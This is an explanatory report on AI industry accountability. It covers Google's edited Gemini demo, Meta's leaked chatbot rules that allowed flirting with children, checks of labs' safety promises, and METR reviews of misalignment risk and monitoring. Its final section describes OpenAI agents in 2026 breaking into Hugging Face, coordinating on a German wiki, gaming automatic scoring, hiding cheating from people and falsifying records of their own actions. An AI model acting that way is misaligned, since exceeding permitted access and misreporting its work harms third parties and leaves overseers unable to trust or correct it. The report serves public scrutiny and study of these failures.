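A demonstration can mislead even when the model produced every answer in it. On 6 December 2023, Google launched Gemini with a video in which someone draws, performs tricks and holds up objects while Gemini appears to watch and talk. Bloomberg Opinion reported within days that the conversation had not happened as shown. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

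Google had published much of the truth itself on launch day. In a blog post for developers, Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, a creative director at the company showed prompts behind several of the scenes. They gave Gemini a good deal of help:

- Shown a single picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a door. It identified rock, paper, scissors after getting all three hand positions together, with the hint "it's a game".
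- For the trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt stated where the ball started and included two worked examples of a swap.
- In the video Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries on a map. In fact the prompt explained the game and gave examples of a right and a wrong guess.

The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The law firm Kelley Drye notes that viewers had to click "more" in the description below the video to see a fuller disclosure about reduced delays and shortened answers. Viewers could not learn from either notice that Gemini had received no live video or speech.

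Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, maintained that the video was "completely real", as were all its prompts and responses (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The Express Tribune's *Google admits to staging Gemini AI demo video* reports that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, also called the prompts and responses real and said his team had made the video "to inspire developers". The claim that the prompts were real is hard to reconcile with the map game, in which the speaker asks Gemini for an idea, while the prompt in Chen's post supplies one. Google has admitted using stills and typed prompts but has not accepted that the result was deceptive.

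The correction took nine months and followed an inquiry by the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that checks whether advertisements are accurate. The division opened the inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) announced the outcome on 12 September 2024. Google agreed to hide the video from search results and not to post it elsewhere, so the division closed the case without ruling on whether the video was misleading. People could still watch it alongside the blog post explaining how Google had made it.

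## Meta's internal rules for chatbots talking with children, 2025

Companies write rules about what their models may do, and outsiders seldom see them. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, drew on a leaked copy of Meta's rules for its chatbots. Among other things, the rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. By the time the article came out on 14 August, Meta had deleted those passages because Reuters had asked about them.

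### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It covered both the company's general assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Staff and contractors who built and trained the models used it to decide which answers were acceptable. Horwitz reported that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

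Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's judgements of its answers. A reviewer following these standards would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, so training on those judgements would not have discouraged such replies. The standards set the minimum Meta would tolerate, and said that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Meta's response to Reuters |
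|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation with a child; praise of a child's looks, even at the age of eight | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Called the passages errors and removed them |
| False information | Untrue claims, including about a named person's health, with a note that they are untrue | Definitive medical, legal or financial advice | No comment on the health example |
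| Demeaning statements | Text that demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race | Other hate speech | No comment on the race example |
| Violent images | Children fighting; someone punching or kicking an elderly person | Death or gore | No comment |

The age limit in the first row is odd because it protected children under 13, who are too young to have a Facebook or Instagram account. Horwitz's article does not mention an equivalent limit for users aged 13 to 17. Meta told Reuters that its policies prohibited any content that sexualises children, but the published passages don't show how reviewers were supposed to apply that rule to teenagers.

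The article's example of the "false medical info" in its headline was closer to libel than to the dangerous medical advice the phrase suggests. The rules let a chatbot write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the story was false. That note protects the first reader, but anyone can copy the story without it. The rules were stricter about actual health advice and banned phrases such as "I recommend".

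The exception on demeaning statements let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz she was puzzled Meta would allow this. A platform letting a user post such a paragraph is different from a company's own product writing it, she said, although the law on the second case is unsettled.

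### Errors, or a policy

Reuters did not name its source for the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine after Reuters sent it questions in early August. As with OpenAI's leaked contracts, the argument then moved from whether the text was real to how it had come about.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He also conceded that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the revised rules. In a letter to the company on 19 August, senators complained that nobody outside Meta could tell what the revisions covered. The letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), asked in particular about violent and false content for children.

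Meta has therefore admitted that it had these rules, but whether they were a mistake is disputed. In Meta's favour, people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it, and a large company can easily have two policies that contradict each other. But the section on children contained several worked examples and a limit at a particular age, so somebody had thought about where to set the limit. The rules look more like a bad decision than a slip. And if Meta had a stricter policy elsewhere, the people training the chatbots were working from the laxer one.

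Meta removed the passages after receiving questions from Reuters "earlier this month", so between 1 and 14 August, which gives a correction lag of −13 to 0 days. The coming article prompted the correction, as also happened when LAION withdrew its image dataset. Senator Markey's office got the order slightly wrong when it wrote to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public.

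Horwitz gave no date for the first version of the rules, so the exposure lag is unknown. The disclosure lag is probably the same length. If the passages were an oversight, though, Meta could argue that it learned of them only when Reuters called.

### Why testing the chatbots was not enough

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the suggestive chatbots resembled children. According to Common Dreams, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had issued a warning about Meta's chatbot four months before the Reuters article.

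None of this could show what the rules were, because a chatbot's bad answer looks the same whatever its cause. The company may have permitted the answer, or it may have forbidden it but either failed to train the model well enough or had a determined user get around the rule.

Even repeated tests of a chatbot may not show an outsider what Meta's rules allow. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes the evidence of Damon McCoy, a professor there who testified as an expert for New Mexico in its lawsuit against Meta. McCoy cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. An outsider who saw forbidden answers that often could wrongly conclude that Meta allowed them. Tests that found no flirting wouldn't prove that Meta prohibited it either, since a chatbot that is allowed to flirt won't necessarily do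 so.

Users also could not extract the rules by asking the chatbot, as they had with Grok's system prompt, because reviewers applied the standards during training. A model trained on reviewers' ratings learns their preferences without a copy of the document they used.

Meta could respond to a bad transcript by promising better enforcement or blaming the user, but it had to explain the standards document as its own decision. Although Willison (2025) thought it understandable that Meta had kept the standards confidential, he called documents like this some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave and wanted AI companies to publish more about such choices.

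### The Senate's questions

The day after the article, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, announced an investigation. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and to produce the following by 19 September:

- every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, with a list of the products they governed
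- the controls that were meant to stop romantic exchanges with users under 18, and what Meta did when it did not know a user's age
- safety reviews and incident reports, including anything prepared for senior leaders
- what Meta had told users, advertisers, app stores and regulators about children's safety
- documents showing who had decided to remove the passages, when and why.

Hawley's requests were good because the drafts would show when Meta wrote the rules, and probably whether someone had inserted the examples carelessly or several people had argued over them. He also wanted to know whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards, a separate question from whether the rules were acceptable.

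Senators from both parties signed the letter of 19 August, which asked Meta to stop targeting advertisements at minors, refer users to mental health services and spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's development (Senator Schatz's office, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). In September, Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Hawley then widened the inquiry beyond Meta, sending document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

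### Teenagers lose access to the characters

In early 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready. Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta* reports that the ban covered users whose stated birth date made them under 18, and users who claimed to be adults but were flagged as likely minors by Meta's age-prediction software.

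This went much further than editing a document, although teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, which the leaked standards had also covered. It is hard to say how much the Reuters article contributed. Meta announced the change about five months after the article and one week before the company was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Character.AI had already banned teenagers from its chatbots the previous autumn.

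### New Mexico's lawsuit

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023, 20 months before the leak, mainly over sexual exploitation and addictive design on its social networks. In January 2026 the court made public some of Meta's internal messages, which help show how far up the company such decisions went, a question the leaked standards leave open. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

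According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, the messages showed Zuckerberg opposing "explicit" conversations with minors but rejecting parental controls, which one employee recalled having "pushed hard for". Meta responded that the documents painted a "flawed and inaccurate picture", as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens* (Gairola, 2026). Nothing in these reports shows that Zuckerberg read or approved the Content Risk Standards.

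In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, though neither sum was a penalty for the chatbot rules.

The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The chatbot finding in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots, but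 doesn't cite the leaked standards. KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) mentions the 2025 investigation just before describing the order, so a reader could easily think that one led to the other.

Biedscheid's reasoning did not depend on the leaked rules. Meta had spent much of the case explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they were not using chatbots as intended. The judge thought such misuse was to be expected. The leaked rules would have supported a stronger charge, since they allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child even when nobody was misusing it.

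The order applies only in New Mexico, and PBS notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and plans to appeal. The five-year compliance period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor, so Meta will report on its own progress twice a year. The measures exclude WhatsApp because it does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers, although the leaked standards had covered chatbots on WhatsApp as well.

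A much larger settlement followed within three weeks. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, announced a deal between Meta and 51 attorneys general, which Fortune valued at up to $18 billion over ten years. The deal ended a lawsuit over addictive design that the states had filed in October 2023, so that case did not begin with the leaked rules either. The court approved the settlement on 26 August, according to the trade site PPC Land.

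The deal limits teenagers' hours on Facebook and Instagram and requires an independent auditor for five years, but does not include New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbots. Torrez told Fortune he had hoped the deal would include the ban (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). He was already drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots.

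## Safety promises checked against the record

Outsiders needed a leak to learn what Meta's chatbot rules allowed. But AI companies have made many safety promises in public, and anyone can compare these with what the companies did later. The checker starts with a dated promise and finds the event that should have triggered it, usually a model release. The checker then looks for the promised report, test or safeguard, and asks about anything missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records policy changes and apparent violations on its website Watchtower.

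Checking a company's safety promises against the public record takes few resources and no inside source, but it can show only that a document is missing. The company may have run the tests without publishing the results. The method also works badly when a promise is too vague to tell whether the company broke it.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means processing power from specialised chips, which the team needed for its experiments.

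Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Days later, six unnamed people said in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its share came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity in between. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", but gave no percentage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

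One source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The source's examples of what it could mean differ enormously in the first year:

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Would "nothing close to 20%" be a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | Yes |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | Not necessarily |
| 20% in total, mostly in the last year | 1% or 2% | No |

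According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%. That would probably rule out the second reading, but not the third. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a percentage of OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 or of its larger total later. The pledge covered only what OpenAI had "secured to date", so if the company's capacity then grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

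The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. When senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting the existing work towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to keep.

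Six sources agree that the team received far less than 20%, and the only reason to doubt them is that they are unnamed. This does not establish that OpenAI broke its promise, which covers four years ending in July 2027. Even then, an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to tell whether the company had kept it.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o. Three unnamed people said the staff had to complete a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks in time for a May launch. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began.

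Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, acknowledged that the timing of the testing was "squeezed". Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Washington Post the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

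OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, describes a much longer period of outside testing. More than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the 13 May launch and continuing for about six weeks after it. The Post's sources were describing the separate catastrophic-risk tests, so the two accounts don't conflict. The testing after launch is less worrying because OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image features first and held back its new voice mode.

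Outsiders would not have known that OpenAI rushed its testing without the insiders. OpenAI has partly admitted the rush, but nobody has shown that it broke its promise, which set no minimum time for testing. A White House spokesperson told the Post only that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments.

### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can easily tell when a promised report is missing. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed, in the White House commitments, to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In mid-April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and said it didn't need one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

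OpenAI had a better argument than Google. The commitments covered models more powerful than those already on the market, and OpenAI had more powerful models than GPT-4.1. Google called its model "experimental", but it was open to the public and ranked first on LMArena in early April, when Meta was advertising Llama 4's second-place ranking.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes a similar dispute from February 2026. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

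The Midas Project asked where the evaluations were. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also done additional evaluations and found the model safe enough to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly timing, and some of the higher score may have come from the longer reasoning. If Google did run the extra tests, its only failure was not publishing them.

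### The SB 53 allegation

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. That January, California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes and to follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also protects whistleblowers.

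On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards for each level of danger. Within five days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, by the following argument:

1. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity capability. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and might deceive them or hide what it can do.
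2. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating.
3. OpenAI did not put those particular safeguards in place before the release.
4. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework.

OpenAI disputed the first step, saying the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

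OpenAI's interpretation would be more persuasive if the company had published it before relying on it, rather than in the report that accompanied the model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had established this. But it has also said it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently, though those benchmarks don't reliably measure long-range autonomy either.

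OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation is disputed, although the two sides agree on most of the facts. A court could settle what the framework means, but would find the autonomy question harder. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company valued at $730 billion.

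The argument returned in July, when experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models used widely inside the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

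### Precise promises and withdrawn ones

A safety promise with a numerical limit leaves less room for dispute. In August 2025 xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not contest the figure but said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later xAI model, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit.

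Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied.

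Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both changes in October as necessary for flexibility. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than stretching its wording after a release, but people who relied on the old policy still had less protection than they thought.

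### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some safety claims can't be checked at all without access to unpublished material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Simplified, the argument had four parts:

- The models probably could not do much serious harm without somebody noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knew about was unlikely to do great damage.
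- Severe misalignment that it had not detected was very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, read a fuller internal version. In October, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk had been low in July. But this was their best guess and rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance will therefore weaken as Anthropic's models become more capable, unless the rest of the argument improves.

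The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably and had no way to discover the mistake.

This was still a fairly light review. The researchers worked only from the report and could not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

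Anthropic has since allowed much closer inspection. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, plus company hardware and workspace. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

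METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive private data to examine a different danger, that AI could take over AI research and speed it up beyond people's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August report lists an updated threshold for this risk among its policy changes, so anyone checking the claim has to establish which version applied.

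The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of better access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

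Publishing more would not settle every dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an evaluator could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An evaluator with full access could confirm whether Anthropic ran a particular test, but might still not know whether passing it meant the model was safe.

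## OpenAI's undisclosed agent intrusions, 2026

METR needed Anthropic's permission to read its unpublished evidence, but outsiders don't need an AI company's permission to study the traces that agents leave on other people's websites. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered or misused several outside systems without permission. Four cases became public between July and September, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a German wiki for programmers, an Australian government statistics site and some US government websites.

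No public evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff intended the intrusions. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The complaints against OpenAI are that it did not notice what its agents were doing and, in at least one case, then waited weeks to tell the people affected.

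### Hugging Face announced the break-in first

Over the weekend of 11 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. By 13 July they had obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents, based on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was running the agents or which AI model they used. Its investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then switched to a model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own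 machines.

This chronology of OpenAI's actions comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service.

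Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its own agents, but told the victim the same day. Its first public account was a little flattering. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, however, the alert concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff connected the two by comparing credentials with Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in four days earlier. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*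 cites unnamed people who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
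- On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal service over which agents had gained administrator-level control. They took it offline and tightened the rules, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The tools had issued alerts twice before the break-in, so this was partly a failure to understand them. OpenAI said the significance of the agents' messages had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

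### What the August reports added

On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first announcement had mentioned neither the number of agents nor the messages, though its staff described the message board at a security conference in early August.

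Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get solutions to the test, but the researchers found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers before the attack began.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious attempts but could not rule out subtler ones. A company's logs are normally the best evidence of what an agent did, so even occasional falsification makes later investigations harder.

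OpenAI set the terms of the study. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist worked on its premises for six days, without payment from OpenAI, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

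The study's dates limited it more than the redactions did. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Its terms excluded the agents' messages in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. By August, agents had already used the German wiki and entered the Australian portal, but no study on these terms would have found either incident.

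Critics objected more to the study's terms than to its findings. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the study to an air-crash inquiry that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argued that groups such as METR must maintain good relations with the companies they investigate, because those companies decide whether to give them access again.

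To its credit, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to fix gaps in the data, though it had planned only two days of access. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Krueger's argument is a reason to discount that praise a little, but the two extra visits improved the study.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents. The report also contained less technical evidence than the account Hugging Face had published in July.

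### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It is 25 years old and had been almost dormant until the agents arrived. They left about 18,000 posts there, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the timeline runs as follows:

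- 24 May: agents start posting lists of links on the wiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices the pages and removes them as spam.
- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents start making backup copies of pages because the moderator is deleting them.
- 22 June: the edits stop.
- 1–2 July: there is a last burst of edits on a different topic.

The agents were using the wiki to share answers to timed research tasks and advice on how to cheat and hide it from people. The moderator saw a flood of odd pages within nine days but had no particular reason to connect them with OpenAI.

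Nobody outside recognised the pages until late August, when a small group of researchers searched for other stray agents after the Hugging Face attack. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. The group asked an AI model to list kinds of public website where agents might be able to leave messages, and the list included early wikis. They shared their findings with Reuters, which published the story on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator's first clean-up.

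### Whose agents were they?

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they worked from the wiki's pages and public server logs. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) and TechSpot describe several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen such a name, including a prankster or another company's agent. Judging by the speed of the edits and the kinds of question, the accounts were probably run by agents taking tests, but many companies test agents.

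According to the server logs, much of the activity came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers. The logs also contained page requests associated with ChatGPT.

The best clue was a series of visits from OpenAI's internet addresses. Such visits are much harder to fake than an account name, but they show only that somebody at OpenAI had looked at the wiki, perhaps after hearing about it from someone else. A hoaxer could have produced some of these signs, but would have had trouble producing all of them.

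After Reuters published its story, OpenAI confirmed the incident and the researchers' attribution. The researchers had relied only on public traces.

Other people quickly found more sites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new ones nearly a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believed these agents belonged to a different group from the Hugging Face attackers, because OpenAI had authorised them to use the web. However, OpenAI had not authorised them to use other people's websites as a message board.

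### When OpenAI learned of the wiki

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. The sources remain anonymous and have had little reason to come forward since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

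Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond to the report because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. The spokesperson added that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison thought this denial quite narrow. It addresses whether the lawyers discouraged investigation, but not whether anyone else at OpenAI decided to keep the wiki secret.

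According to Nolan, OpenAI's later statement also left out when the company had learned of the activity. OpenAI called the wiki incident an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and said the industry has no standard for reporting such cases.

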